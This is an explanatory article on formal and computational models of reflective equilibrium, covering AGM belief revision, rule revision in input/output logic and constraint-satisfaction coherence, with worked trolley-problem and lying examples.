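# Computational models of reflective equilibrium and coherence-based belief revision

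## What reflective equilibrium is and why people try to compute it

Reflective equilibrium is a method for working out what to think, most often about right and wrong, by adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit each other. The term also refers to the state this process aims to reach. Nelson Goodman described the procedure for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls brought it into ethics and named it in 1971. In the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Carl Knight calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

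In a smaller literature, researchers try to state the method precisely enough to prove theorems about it or run it on a computer. This work is part of coherence-based belief revision, the study of rules for making a set of beliefs more coherent, whatever the beliefs are about. Its main questions are whether the revision ever stops, whether it can stop at more than one set of beliefs, and whether different people reach the same set.

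### One conflict and its repairs

Many people find the principle that it is always obligatory to save as many lives as possible attractive. But suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander on a footbridge could stop it by pushing a large man into its path, which would kill him. Many people judge that the bystander must not push. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) use trolley cases as their running illustration in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* and spell out why the principle and the judgment conflict. If it is wrong to sacrifice the one person, and nobody can save both the one and the five, then it is not always obligatory to save the largest number.

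Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Here the judgment and the fact about the case together entail that the principle is false. A set of statements is consistent when all of them can be true together, so these three are inconsistent. Someone might still believe all three for years without noticing, because they never accept both a sentence and its explicit denial.

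The reasoner can resolve the clash in several ways. They can keep the principle and accept that pushing the man is right, which philosophers call biting the bullet. They can keep the judgment and drop the principle. They can re-examine the case, since the clash also depends on the claim that nobody can save all six people. Or they can revise the principle, for example by giving intended harm more weight than harm caused as a side effect.

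Each repair creates a problem elsewhere. The original principle also entails that a bystander should switch a trolley away from five people and towards one. Many people accept that verdict, and dropping the principle leaves it unsupported. The rewritten principle may keep both verdicts, but it is more complicated, and it will yield answers the reasoner may not like in cases they had not thought about, such as painkillers that shorten a life or the bombing of a munitions factory.

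Dropping any one of the three sentences restores consistency, and the contradiction itself gives no reason to prefer one repair to another. A single contradiction like this has three minimal repairs, so ten unrelated ones have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of repairs. That is too many to work through by hand, which is one reason to use a computer.

Consistency is also a weak requirement, because even unrelated judgments can be consistent. Norman Daniels, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, asks for coherence, meaning that some of the beliefs must also support others or give the best explanation of them. A major difference between the formal models is how they measure that support.

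### Goodman, Rawls and considered judgments

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman asked how anyone could justify a rule of inference. He answered that rules and particular inferences justify each other. People should give up a rule that conflicts with inferences they firmly accept, and an inference that conflicts with a rule they won't give up because it accounts so well for everything else. Goodman granted that this justification is circular but considered the circle virtuous.

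Rawls adopted the idea in *A Theory of Justice*. He proposed that fair principles for a society are those that people would choose if they did not know what place in it they would occupy. These principles must also match what people judge to be just on reflection. Where they do not, either the set-up of the thought experiment or the judgments must change. Rawls expected any acceptable theory to condemn religious intolerance and racial discrimination, but he held that even convictions like these are open to revision in principle.

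Rawls's procedure starts from considered judgments, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge well. This excludes judgments people make while frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain or lose money by the answer, as well as judgments they have little confidence in.

The confidence filter is controversial. Knight imagines a person with far-right convictions who is also drawn, faintly and without confidence, to equality and liberty. The filter would discard the judgments that might have corrected the rest. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method is more plausible without the filter, both in ethics and in general. The dispute matters in practice to anyone building a model because it determines which judgments the model starts with.

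Considered judgments can be general as well as particular. For example, many people are more confident that slavery is wrong than they are of any verdict about a trolley case. Partly for this reason, Beisbart and his co-authors use the term "commitments" for the statements on a topic that a person accepts at a given time. Initial commitments are those the person holds before any adjusting begins. A theory, in their usage, is a consistent set of principles meant to systematize the commitments. The same sentence can belong to both the theory and the commitments.

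### Narrow and wide equilibrium

A narrow equilibrium involves only principles and judgments. It mostly smooths out irregularities in what a person already thinks, but it can still produce surprises, as in Daniels's example of rationing medical care. Many people begin by thinking that rationing by age is as bad as rationing by race. Then they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule that rations by age over whole lifetimes does not create the inequality between persons that a racial rule would. Some come to accept age rationing under certain conditions while rejecting racial rationing as firmly as before.

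A narrow equilibrium leaves open whether a person should have held those views to begin with. One person may settle into a coherent set of utilitarian principles and judgments, and another into a coherent Kantian set. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (first published in 1979), Daniels (2010) traces this problem to the picture of a moral theory as just two tiers, judgments and principles. On that picture, he argues, the problem of justification is intractable unless one grants the judgments a special status.

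Wide equilibrium adds rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about topics like personal identity, psychology or how societies work. Daniels also requires the background theories to have some independent support. For example, a theory of free will that rests on a judgment about justice adds no support for that judgment.

New factual beliefs can also lead people to give up a principle, even if their moral arguments stay the same. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, a survey of recent work, report an example from Manuel Cordes. British law long had a principle against trying a person again for the same crime. DNA testing changed what people believed about old cases, so the principle began to clash with their convictions about those cases, and Britain gave it up.

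Wide equilibrium in its pure form is unattainable because the arguments one might consider are endless. A computer model has to limit what it considers. The 2021 model uses a fixed pool of sentences, so it is closer to narrow equilibrium than to the wide equilibrium most moral philosophers say they want.

### State, process and justification

Informal accounts often fail to distinguish what an equilibrium is, how a reasoner reaches one, and why being in one should justify anything. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, separate the method's static side (agreement between commitments and principles) from its dynamic side (the mutual adjustment that leads to this agreement).

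A definition of reflective equilibrium must require more than agreement between a reasoner's commitments and their theory, because there are two trivial ways to reach agreement. The reasoner could pick any theory and change every commitment to match it, or take a coherent set of their present commitments and declare the whole list to be their theory. Either way, the fit would be perfect but the reasoner would have learned nothing. A usable definition therefore also needs to tie the reasoner to their initial commitments and favor theories that account for a lot with few principles. Beisbart and Brun defend versions of both requirements.

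Defining the state of equilibrium does not specify a process for reaching it. Finnur Dellsén, whose work Brun and colleagues summarize, defines equilibrium in terms of probabilities and gives no procedure for reaching it. Conversely, a specified procedure can cycle without settling or stop short of agreement, and Beisbart and Brun accept that a reasoner may never reach equilibrium from some starting points. Philosophers also differ on what the process describes. Some take it as a method for conducting inquiry, while others take it as an after-the-fact reconstruction, a series of adjustments by which a thinker could have come to their present view, whether or not they actually reasoned that way.

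One objection to treating equilibrium as justification is that a badly mistaken view can be perfectly coherent. A gambler may believe that a losing streak makes a win more likely, for example, and bet accordingly. Beisbart and Brun reply that coherence can raise the credibility that some commitments already have on other grounds, though it cannot create credibility from nothing. A program that finds equilibria does not settle this dispute.

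### Two kinds of convergence

Rawls saw that there might be no unique equilibrium even for one person, and that both the person's initial judgments and the course of their reflection could affect where they end up. He set the matter aside, but later writers distinguish two questions in it.

Intrapersonal convergence means that a person who starts from a given set of views always reaches the same end point, whatever choices they make on the way. It would fail in the trolley case if the same person, from the same starting views, could finish either with the simple principle and no objection to pushing, or with the rewritten principle and the objection intact. Interpersonal convergence means that people with different starting points reach the same end point. A method could achieve the first without the second if each person had only one possible end point but those end points differed. Baumgaertner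 and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, conclude that the literature has underestimated how hard it is to achieve both.

Critics treat a failure to converge as arbitrariness when it occurs within one person and as relativism when it occurs between people. Knight reports a reply from T. M. Scanlon, who is less troubled. He suggests that when two people's equilibria differ, one should go back to the point where they diverged and ask who chose better there. If neither did, perhaps both views are justified. One can calculate or observe how much convergence a given procedure produces, but how much it ought to produce is a philosophical question that the formal work does not settle.

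### The complaint that the method is too vague

Brun and colleagues joke that philosophers tend to name reflective equilibrium when a funding agency asks about their method. The joke has a point because, loosely described, the method is to consider all the reasons one has and resolve conflicts as one judges best, and it is hard to see what else anybody could do. Peter Singer called the wide version "close to vacuous". McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, objects that the method absorbs disputes about how to do ethics instead of settling them. Timothy Williamson doubted that it had a core idea anyone could spell out consistently.

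Defenders can answer part of this informally. Scanlon points out that the method forbids declaring a class of judgments justified in advance or barring a class from consideration. That is a real restriction, but it yields no prediction about the trolley case. Beisbart, Betz and Brun found that even the most elaborate accounts give no rules for choosing the principles and use metaphors to explain equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun add that a defender with a loose account can switch between versions of the method as the objections change.

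A formal model prevents that move because, once its rules are fixed, anyone can check what follows from them, including results its makers would rather not have found. A single working model is enough to answer Williamson's doubt about consistency, but it doesn't settle whether the model captures what Rawls or Goodman had in mind.

### Four formal approaches and five kinds of evidence

The trolley conflict looks different in each of the main formal traditions.

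- **Logic.** Belief revision theory gives conditions that any reasonable change must meet when a new sentence contradicts old ones, for example that the reasoner should not discard more than necessary.
- **Constraint satisfaction.** Principle and judgment become points in a network with weighted positive and negative links, and the task is to accept some and reject others so as to respect as much of the weight as possible.
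- **Optimization.** Each combination of theory and commitments gets a score, and the reasoner moves to combinations that score higher.
- **Probability.** The reasoner has degrees of belief, and the question becomes which comprehensive theory those degrees of belief support best.

Some claims about these models rest on proofs and others on simulations. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a page from Betz's research group DebateLab@KIT, reports a proof that the process in the 2021 model must reach a fixed point, a state that a further round of revision leaves unchanged. Such proofs don't show how often the fixed point is a good one. Researchers use simulations to estimate frequencies, but the results hold only for the model and the artificial examples they chose. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*,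 found that the 2021 model does not yield unique outputs but does increase agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter, using a different model, found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

Worked cases test whether a real argument fits into the formal parts of a model. Tanja Rechnitzer has reconstructed one of Judith Jarvis Thomson's articles on trolley cases as an exercise in reflective equilibrium. A single case can expose a gap in a model but cannot show that the model works in general.

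Experiments provide evidence about whether people reason this way and what interferes when they try. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral puzzles swayed professional philosophers, and that neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. This matters for intrapersonal convergence because a model can show that many end points are possible, but not which chance influences push a person towards one of them.

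Tests of language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, can show whether a system contradicts itself less when it compares its own answers. A separate test is needed to measure whether the answers it keeps are any better, and in ethics there is seldom an agreed set of correct answers to compare them with.

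## The logic of belief revision applied to moral principles and legal norms

In 1985, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's *On the logic of theory change* gave belief revision theory its standard form, known as AGM after their initials. AGM treats principles, verdicts on cases and plain facts all as sentences, with no special category for morality, and describes how a reasoner may give some of them up when they clash.

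### Belief sets and how they change

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) reports Isaac Levi's reading, on which K contains what a person's beliefs oblige them to accept, whether or not they have noticed it.

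A belief set can change in three ways:

- **Expansion**, K+p, adds p and removes nothing, even if the result is a contradiction. Formally, K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- **Contraction**, K÷p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- **Revision**, K∗p, adds p and removes whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of contraction and expansion: K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p. To accept p, an agent first stops believing its negation, then adds p. Expansion involves no choices, so every choice in a revision occurs in the contraction.

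Contraction has six basic postulates:

- **Closure:** K÷p is itself a belief set.
- **Inclusion:** K÷p contains nothing that was not in K.
- **Success:** p is not in K÷p, unless p is a logical truth.
- **Vacuity:** if p was not in K, nothing changes.
- **Extensionality:** removing logically equivalent sentences has the same result.
- **Recovery:** K ⊆ (K÷p)+p, so putting p back restores everything that was lost.

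Revision also has six basic postulates. Closure and extensionality carry over from contraction. Success now requires K∗p, the result of revising K by p, to contain p. Inclusion requires K∗p to contain nothing beyond K+p, the expansion of K by p. Under vacuity, revision is the same as expansion when p is consistent with K. Consistency requires K∗p to be consistent whenever p is.

Recovery is the most disputed of these. Suppose someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. New information makes them give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later they learn that George is a shoplifter. If their contraction satisfied recovery, they must now believe again that he is a mass murderer, because the contraction kept the sentence "if George is a criminal, George is a mass murderer", which followed from the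 old belief and does not on its own imply that George is a criminal. Logicians have tried to contract belief sets without recovery, but the best-known attempt has the odd result that a scholar cannot separately give up beliefs about where the car is parked and who wrote *The Tempest*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2026, still lists finding a plausible alternative as an open problem.

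### A ban on lying

A householder is hiding a family from soldiers, who come to the door and ask whether anyone is inside. The householder could answer "no". Let l mean that this answer would be a lie, and w that it would be wrong. The householder starts with two beliefs:

- the ban on lying, applied to this case: if the answer is a lie, it is wrong (l → w);
- the factual premise: the answer is a lie (l).

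Together they imply w. But the householder thinks about the family and judges that the answer would not be wrong. Under the Levi identity, the householder must first contract by w and then add ¬w.

Up to logical equivalence, K contains eight sentences: l, w, l∧w, l∨w, l→w, w→l, l↔w and the tautology. A remainder is a subset of K that does not imply w, but would if any other sentence from K were added. If the answer is not wrong, it either is or isn't a lie. Each remainder leaves one of these two possibilities open, so there are exactly two remainders.

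| What the householder keeps | Beliefs after removing w | Beliefs after adding ¬w |
|---|---|---|
| The factual premise | Cn(l) | The answer is a lie, and it is not wrong |
| The ban | Cn(l↔w) | The answer is not a lie, and it is not wrong |
| Only what both remainders share | Cn(w→l) | The answer is not wrong, with no view on whether it is a lie |

People do reason as the middle row describes, though it may look like a trick. They might say that a statement is a lie only if the listener has a right to the truth, and that the soldiers have no such right.

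The 1985 construction, partial meet contraction, uses a selection function to pick the best remainders and keeps the beliefs they share. Alchourrón and his co-authors proved that an operation satisfies the six contraction postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. Always picking a single remainder keeps too much. In a richer language, each remainder allows only one fully specified situation in which the answer is innocent, so the householder would end up with beliefs about irrelevant details, such as whether the soldiers had eaten breakfast. If the function always picks every remainder, the revised belief set contains only the new judgment and its consequences, which is too little.

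### Choosing by entrenchment

An entrenchment ordering ranks sentences by how reluctant the reasoner is to give them up. If p entails q, then q is at least as entrenched as p, because the reasoner cannot give up q and keep p. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its least entrenched conjunct. Sentences outside the belief set K are at the bottom, and only logical truths are at the top. When the reasoner contracts by p, a belief q survives if p is less entrenched than "p or q".

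Suppose the householder would sooner give up the ban than deny that the answer is a lie. We can represent this by putting l, l∨w and w→l at level 2, and w, l→w, l∧w and l↔w at level 1. When w is removed, the factual premise l survives because l∨w is at a higher level than w. The ban l→w does not survive, because w∨(l→w) is equivalent to l→w, which is at the same level as w. The householder ends up in the first row of the table.

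If l→w and l↔w move up to level 2 and l and l∨w move down to level 1, the ban passes the test and the factual premise fails it, so the outcome is the second row. If all seven sentences are at the same level, both beliefs fail and the outcome is the third row, so a tie leads to caution rather than an arbitrary choice.

For a given belief set and ordering, a revision has only one outcome. This is a form of intrapersonal convergence, but it covers a single step and depends entirely on the ordering. Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by explanatory power and informational value, which favors laws of nature over single observations. A moral version would favor principles over verdicts, which many people would resist in the soldiers' case.

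People with the same belief set can also have different belief bases. A belief base contains only the sentences someone holds in their own right, from which their other beliefs are derived. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. These two bases have the same logical consequences, so Abe and Bob have the same belief set. Both then learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Two people can therefore agree about every moral question put to them and still disagree after hearing the same argument.

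### Repealing a law that nobody wrote

AGM grew out of a problem in law. Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) studied contradictions and ambiguous repeals in legal codes and resolved them with partial orderings, which can leave some pairs of items unranked. According to PhilArchive's summary, *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* contained the initial ideas for the later theory of belief change.

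The difficulty arises when a legislator cancels a norm that the code implies but does not state. In *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) give the example of a regulation that names Brasília as the capital and requires the federal administration to be in the capital. A new rule placing the administration in Rio de Janeiro conflicts with the implied requirement that it be in Brasília. Lawyers can remove that requirement by dropping the rule that names the capital, the rule that the administration be in the capital, or both. The first two options keep as much of the regulation as possible, like the two remainders in the lying example, while dropping both rules is the cautious option.

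Lawyers have their own entrenchment orderings. A rule from a higher authority takes precedence over one from a lower authority, a later rule over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. But these criteria can conflict, as when a later general rule contradicts an earlier specific one.

Judges have repaired the same conflict between legal rules in different ways. In 2014 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice treated WhatsApp messages on a seized phone as ongoing communication, so the police needed an interception order to read them. In 2016 the same court treated such messages as stored data, which the police could read under an ordinary search order. Maranhão and colleagues formalize the conflict and find five rules, any one of which a court could drop to resolve it. The court dropped one in 2014 and another in 2016. Maranhão and colleagues regard this indeterminacy as a real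 feature of legal reasoning that a model should display. On that view, a program for moral reflection could usefully list the possible repairs even if it could not choose among them.

### When norms are rules

So far the ban on lying has been treated as a sentence that can be true or false, but many norms are not obviously like that. For example, Norwegian law requires most shops to close on Sundays. Stolpe (2010) argues in *Norm-system revision* that this is more naturally seen as a stipulation than as a truth about the world. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, therefore treats a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that x is required in situation a.

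The simplest version, called simple-minded output, defines what a code G requires in situation a as out(G, a) = Cn(G(Cn(a))). Here Cn(a) is everything that follows from a, and G(Cn(a)) contains the requirement x of every norm whose condition is in Cn(a). The outer Cn adds whatever follows from those requirements. The situation itself is not automatically among the requirements. In ordinary logic every premise follows from itself, and if norms worked that way, people ought to do whatever they did.

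Recovery fails in this setting. Suppose, for example, that a code requires truthfulness towards everyone, and therefore towards murderers. If a legislator removes the duty to murderers, the general duty has to go too, since it implies the one removed, but the duty to everyone who is not a murderer can stay. If the legislator later restores the duty to murderers, the code again covers both groups, but the general duty does not return. When nothing is known about a listener, simple-minded output gives no duty, because the situation implies neither that the listener is a murderer nor that they are not.

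Basic output, a stronger version, allows reasoning by cases. Every listener either is or is not a murderer, and truthfulness is required in both cases, so the general duty returns. This agrees with the finding that *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2016) reports: basic output, unlike simple-minded output, can satisfy recovery. Reusable output, which feeds requirements back in as if they were facts, has the same problem as simple-minded output.

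Stolpe found that two postulates, input dependence and local recovery, replace recovery in the simple-minded case. Under input dependence, removing a duty can only affect norms whose conditions are the same or more general, so lifting the ban on lying to murderers cannot affect a separate ban on lying to judges. Local recovery guarantees that if the legislator restores the duty under its original condition or a more general one, the code regains everything it lost under that condition. With closure, inclusion, success and extensionality, these two postulates exactly characterize partial meet contraction for rules.

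| Operation on rules | Postulates that hold | Postulates that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction, simple-minded output | Closure, inclusion, success, vacuity, extensionality, input dependence, local recovery | Recovery |
| Contraction, reusable output | Not all of closure, inclusion, success, vacuity and recovery together | At least one of those five |
| Contraction, basic output | All six AGM postulates can hold together | None |
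| Revision, simple-minded output | Closure, inclusion, success, consistency under the new norm's own condition | Extensionality, in one limiting case |

Revision does better than contraction because the Levi identity does not rely on recovery. Maranhão and colleagues report a theorem that a rule contraction satisfying the other five postulates always yields a revision satisfying all six. Stolpe's counterexample, which is unlikely to arise in legislation, shows that extensionality needs a restriction. Two norms that each require only a logical truth are equivalent, since neither imposes a substantive requirement. But before adding such a norm, revision by the Levi identity removes its opposite, a norm that requires something impossible, and the opposites of two equivalent norms may not be equivalent.

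Consistency also becomes local, meaning that a revised code only has to give workable instructions under the new norm's own condition. Stolpe imagines someone who volunteers for both the fire brigade and the Red Cross mountain rescue. If a fire and an avalanche happen at once in distant places, the volunteer cannot perform both duties, but it was not irrational to sign up for both.

Belief bases are easier to apply to norms. If a code is an explicit list of rules, a contraction removes at least one rule from every minimal group that implies the unwanted norm, and Boella and colleagues show that two of Sven Ove Hansson's theorems about belief bases still hold for such lists. But contraction deletes whole rules. If the list contains only a general ban on lying, removing the duty not to lie to murderers leaves no ban. Maranhão's refinement operator avoids this by first splitting the ban into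 a rule for murderers and a rule for everyone else, then deleting the general ban and the rule for murderers. The result is a qualified principle, which is often what a person wants when a case conflicts with a principle they otherwise like.

### Whether revision has to settle

Daniel Bonevac argued in *Reflection without Equilibrium* (2004) that the result of revision may depend on its order and that the process need not settle. The lying example shows that AGM permits both. Suppose the householder is certain throughout that the answer would be a lie. If they adopt the ban and then think about the soldiers, the success postulate requires them to accept their new judgment, so they give up the ban. If they think about the soldiers first and then adopt the ban, they give up the judgment. Someone who keeps returning to both will alternate between the two views forever without violating any postulate.

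Two further AGM postulates, superexpansion and subexpansion, limit the problem. Together they imply that if q is consistent with K∗p, then revising by p and then by q gives the same result as revising once by "p and q". Order therefore makes no difference as long as accepting either sentence does not lead the reasoner to reject the other. This result does not cover cases where the sentences conflict, and reflective equilibrium is meant to resolve such conflicts.

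One reply is to drop the rule that the newest sentence must be accepted. In semi-revision, the reasoner adds the new sentence to their belief base and then restores consistency by giving up either an old belief or the new sentence. The householder now has a third option, which is to reject their judgment about the soldiers. If they also keep one strict ranking of a finite list of sentences, and always give up the lowest-ranked sentence in a conflict, they can't return to a set of beliefs they have abandoned, because each change replaces lower-ranked sentences with a higher-ranked one.

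The order in which conflicts are resolved can still matter, though. Suppose someone gives up a verdict because it clashes with a principle, and later gives up the principle because it clashes with a firmer conviction. They have then lost a verdict that was compatible with that conviction. Someone who started from the firmer conviction would have rejected the principle and could still accept the verdict. The obvious remedy is to remember discarded beliefs and reconsider them later. A deeper difficulty is that reflection can change the ranking itself, and the revisions could then cycle without settling.

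Beisbart and colleagues count Bonevac among the critics of reflective equilibrium and suggest that such debates may be premature until someone states the method precisely. Their fixed-point proof for their own model answers half of the objection, but only for a fixed pool of sentences, whereas real people keep meeting new cases. The proof also does not address order dependence, and in simulations of the model, one starting point can lead to several end points.

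### Semi-revision as a model of reflective equilibrium

Semi-revision is a natural starting point for expressing reflective equilibrium in this framework, because neither a principle nor a judgment should be accepted merely because it was added last. Freivogel (2021), in *Modelling Reflective Equilibrium with Belief Revision Theory*, builds on Erik Olsson's interpretation of semi-revision as a coherentist procedure that adds the new sentence and then repairs the belief system as a whole.

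The procedure needs belief bases because an inconsistent belief set doesn't show which beliefs the reasoner started with. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so the only inconsistent belief set contains every sentence in the language. An inconsistent base still lists the ban, the factual premise and the judgment separately, so a reasoner can repair it.

Freivogel points out that Olsson's version has no way to compare how stable two states are, and a definition of equilibrium needs some notion of stability. He adds a comparative notion and defines operations that describe both the state of equilibrium and the process of reaching it. He shows that these operations satisfy postulates of rational belief change. Mutual adjustment can therefore be stated in the same terms as the rest of the theory, which counts against the charge that it is only a metaphor. This does not show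 whether people who use these operations would end up agreeing.

### What minimal change leaves out

*Belief Revision*, a paper on the philosopher John Pollock's website, argues that theories like AGM are too abstract and ignore aspects of rational thought that any true principle of revision would have to mention. Two of these omissions are especially relevant to reflective equilibrium.

AGM does not favor simple or powerful principles. It is designed to lose as little as possible, so it treats a long list of unconnected verdicts as no worse than a short theory that implies them all. By inclusion, a revised belief set contains only what follows from the old beliefs and the new sentence, so a reasoner can adopt a new unifying principle only if someone first thinks of it and supplies it as input. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, argues that reflective equilibrium should give an active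 role to theoretical virtues such as simplicity and broad scope, and for this purpose uses the 2021 optimization model, which scores systematicity directly. Entrenchment could reflect such virtues if a reasoner ranked simple principles highly, but the reasoner would have to judge their simplicity beforehand, outside AGM.

AGM also cannot combine several weak considerations into a strong one. Because a conjunction is only as entrenched as its least entrenched part, a principle that is more entrenched than each of ten judgments is also more entrenched than all ten together. Many people would keep a principle after one conflicting judgment but abandon it after the tenth, and no fixed entrenchment ordering can represent this behavior.

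## Coherence as constraint satisfaction

In models based on constraint satisfaction, ten weak considerations can outweigh a strong one because the model adds them up. The philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt give the standard definition of coherence for these models in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (*Cognitive Science*, 1998). They apply it to about a dozen problems, from understanding an ambiguous sentence to justifying moral principles by reflective equilibrium.

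### The definition and an example

A coherence problem consists of a finite set of elements, here statements, and constraints that each link two of them. A positive constraint links statements that fit together, such as a principle and a verdict it implies, while a negative constraint links statements that conflict. Each constraint has a numerical weight that represents its strength.

The task is to divide the elements into an accepted set A and a rejected set R so that coherence, W, is as large as possible. W is the total weight of the constraints the division satisfies. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements in the same set, and a negative constraint if it puts them in different sets. A division can violate any constraint and lose only that constraint's weight, so the best division may accept two statements that contradict each other.

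Take two principles and two verdicts about trolley cases:

- **Most lives:** it is always obligatory to save as many lives as possible.
- **No killing:** it is always wrong to kill one person to save others.
- **Switch:** the bystander should switch the trolley away from five people and towards one.
- **Don't push:** the bystander must not push the man off the footbridge.

Suppose that *Most lives* supports *Switch* and conflicts with *Don't push*, each with weight 4, and that *No killing* supports *Don't push* and conflicts with *Switch*, each with weight 3. Accepting *Most lives* and *Switch* and rejecting the other two statements satisfies all four constraints, so W is 14. But the opposite division, which accepts *No killing* and *Don't push*, also satisfies all four.

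This would happen with any weights, because both conditions depend only on whether two elements are in the same set. Swapping the accepted and rejected sets therefore never changes W. Unless some elements have a special status, every coherence problem has at least two best answers, one of which accepts exactly the elements that another rejects.

Thagard and Verbeurgt call a coherence problem "pure" if no element is favored for acceptance. In a "foundational" problem, the reasoner accepts some elements outright. In a "discriminating" problem, some elements are favored but can still be rejected. All the coherence theories that researchers had programmed before Thagard and Verbeurgt's paper were discriminating.

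A modeler can give the verdicts an advantage by adding a special element that the reasoner always accepts and linking it to each verdict. The link to Switch has weight 2, and the link to Don't push, the firmer conviction, has weight 3. The weights now add up to 19.

| Accepted statements | Weight lost | W |
|---|---|---|
| No killing, Don't push | 2 (priority of Switch) | 17 |
| Most lives, Switch | 3 (priority of Don't push) | 16 |
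| Switch, Don't push | 7 (each principle's link to the verdict it supports) | 12 |
| All four | 7 (each principle's link to the verdict it conflicts with) | 12 |

Many people accept both verdicts and neither principle, a combination that scores only 12 here. They might prefer a principle that gives intended harm more weight than side effects, but the procedure cannot generate one. If someone adds this principle and links it positively to each verdict with weight 6, accepting it and both verdicts scores 24, compared with 23 for the best division that rejects a verdict. W is then the same whether each older principle is accepted or rejected, because accepting it gains as much from one verdict as it loses from the other.

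### Why the best division is hard to find

A computer can easily check all 16 divisions of four statements and confirm that 17 is the highest score. Thagard and Verbeurgt call this the exhaustive algorithm. But the number of divisions doubles with each new statement, so 100 statements have about 1.27 × 10³⁰.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram conjectured in 1991 that maximizing coherence is intractable. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that it is NP-hard using MAX CUT, the problem of splitting a set of points joined by weighted lines into two groups so that the lines between the groups have the greatest total weight. A coherence problem with only negative constraints is exactly this problem. A fast general method for maximizing coherence would therefore also solve MAX CUT, and with it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A method is fast in this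 sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Conflict among the constraints makes the problem difficult. If some division satisfies all of them, we can find it easily by placing one statement in either set and following the links from it to place the others. Moral reflection usually starts because no such division exists.

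### Three shortcuts

The incremental algorithm takes the statements one at a time and puts each where it adds more weight, given the statements already placed. It rejects a statement when there is a tie. In the trolley example, everything depends on the order:

- Switch, Most lives, Don't push, No killing: the algorithm accepts Most lives and Switch, for a score of 16.
- Don't push, No killing, Switch, Most lives: it accepts No killing and Don't push, for a score of 17.
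- Both principles, then both verdicts: it accepts only the verdicts, for a score of 12.

The same reasoner with the same links reaches three end points, so intrapersonal convergence fails. Thagard and Verbeurgt don't recommend the algorithm, but they suggest that people with limited attention and memory may reason somewhat like this.

The greedy algorithm starts with a random division and repeatedly moves whichever statement raises W most, until no single move helps. If it starts by accepting everything except No killing, it rejects Don't push and stops at a score of 16. To reach 17, it would have to move all four statements, and every possible first move lowers the score. If it starts by accepting all four statements, it stops at once with a score of 12.

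Semidefinite programming is guaranteed to achieve, on average, at least 0.878 of the greatest possible W. Tossing a coin for each statement would achieve half of the total weight on average. Michel Goemans and David Williamson devised the method for MAX CUT in 1994, and Thagard and Verbeurgt showed that it also applies to coherence. The method replaces each yes-or-no choice with an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions. A computer can quickly find a nearly optimal arrangement, in which the arrows of positively linked statements tend to point the same way and those of negatively linked statements tend to point in opposite ways. The method then cuts the space in two at random through the center and accepts the statements on the special element's side.

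### The network algorithm

The method that Thagard uses most is connectionist, which means that it runs on a simple artificial neural network. Each statement becomes a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. Positive constraints become links with positive weights, and negative constraints become links with negative weights. On every cycle the program updates all the units at once. It first adds up the input to each unit j from its neighbors:

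netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ(t)

It then computes the new activation, where d is a small decay rate:

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − d) + netⱼ(1 − aⱼ(t)), if netⱼ is positive

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − d) + netⱼ(aⱼ(t) + 1), otherwise

When the activations stop changing, the program accepts every statement whose unit is above zero. This state is a fixed point of the procedure.

The trolley example can be run with the weights divided by 10, d set to 0.05, the special element held at 1 and the four statements starting at 0.01. On the first cycle, "Don't push" receives 0.3 from the special element, 0.003 from "No killing" and −0.004 from "Most lives", for a total of 0.299. Its new activation is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.299 × 0.99, which is about 0.31.

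| Cycle | Most lives | No killing | Switch | Don't push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 6 | −0.29 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 11 | −0.71 | 0.61 | −0.12 | 0.93 |
| Settled | −0.94 | 0.92 | −0.90 | 0.95 |

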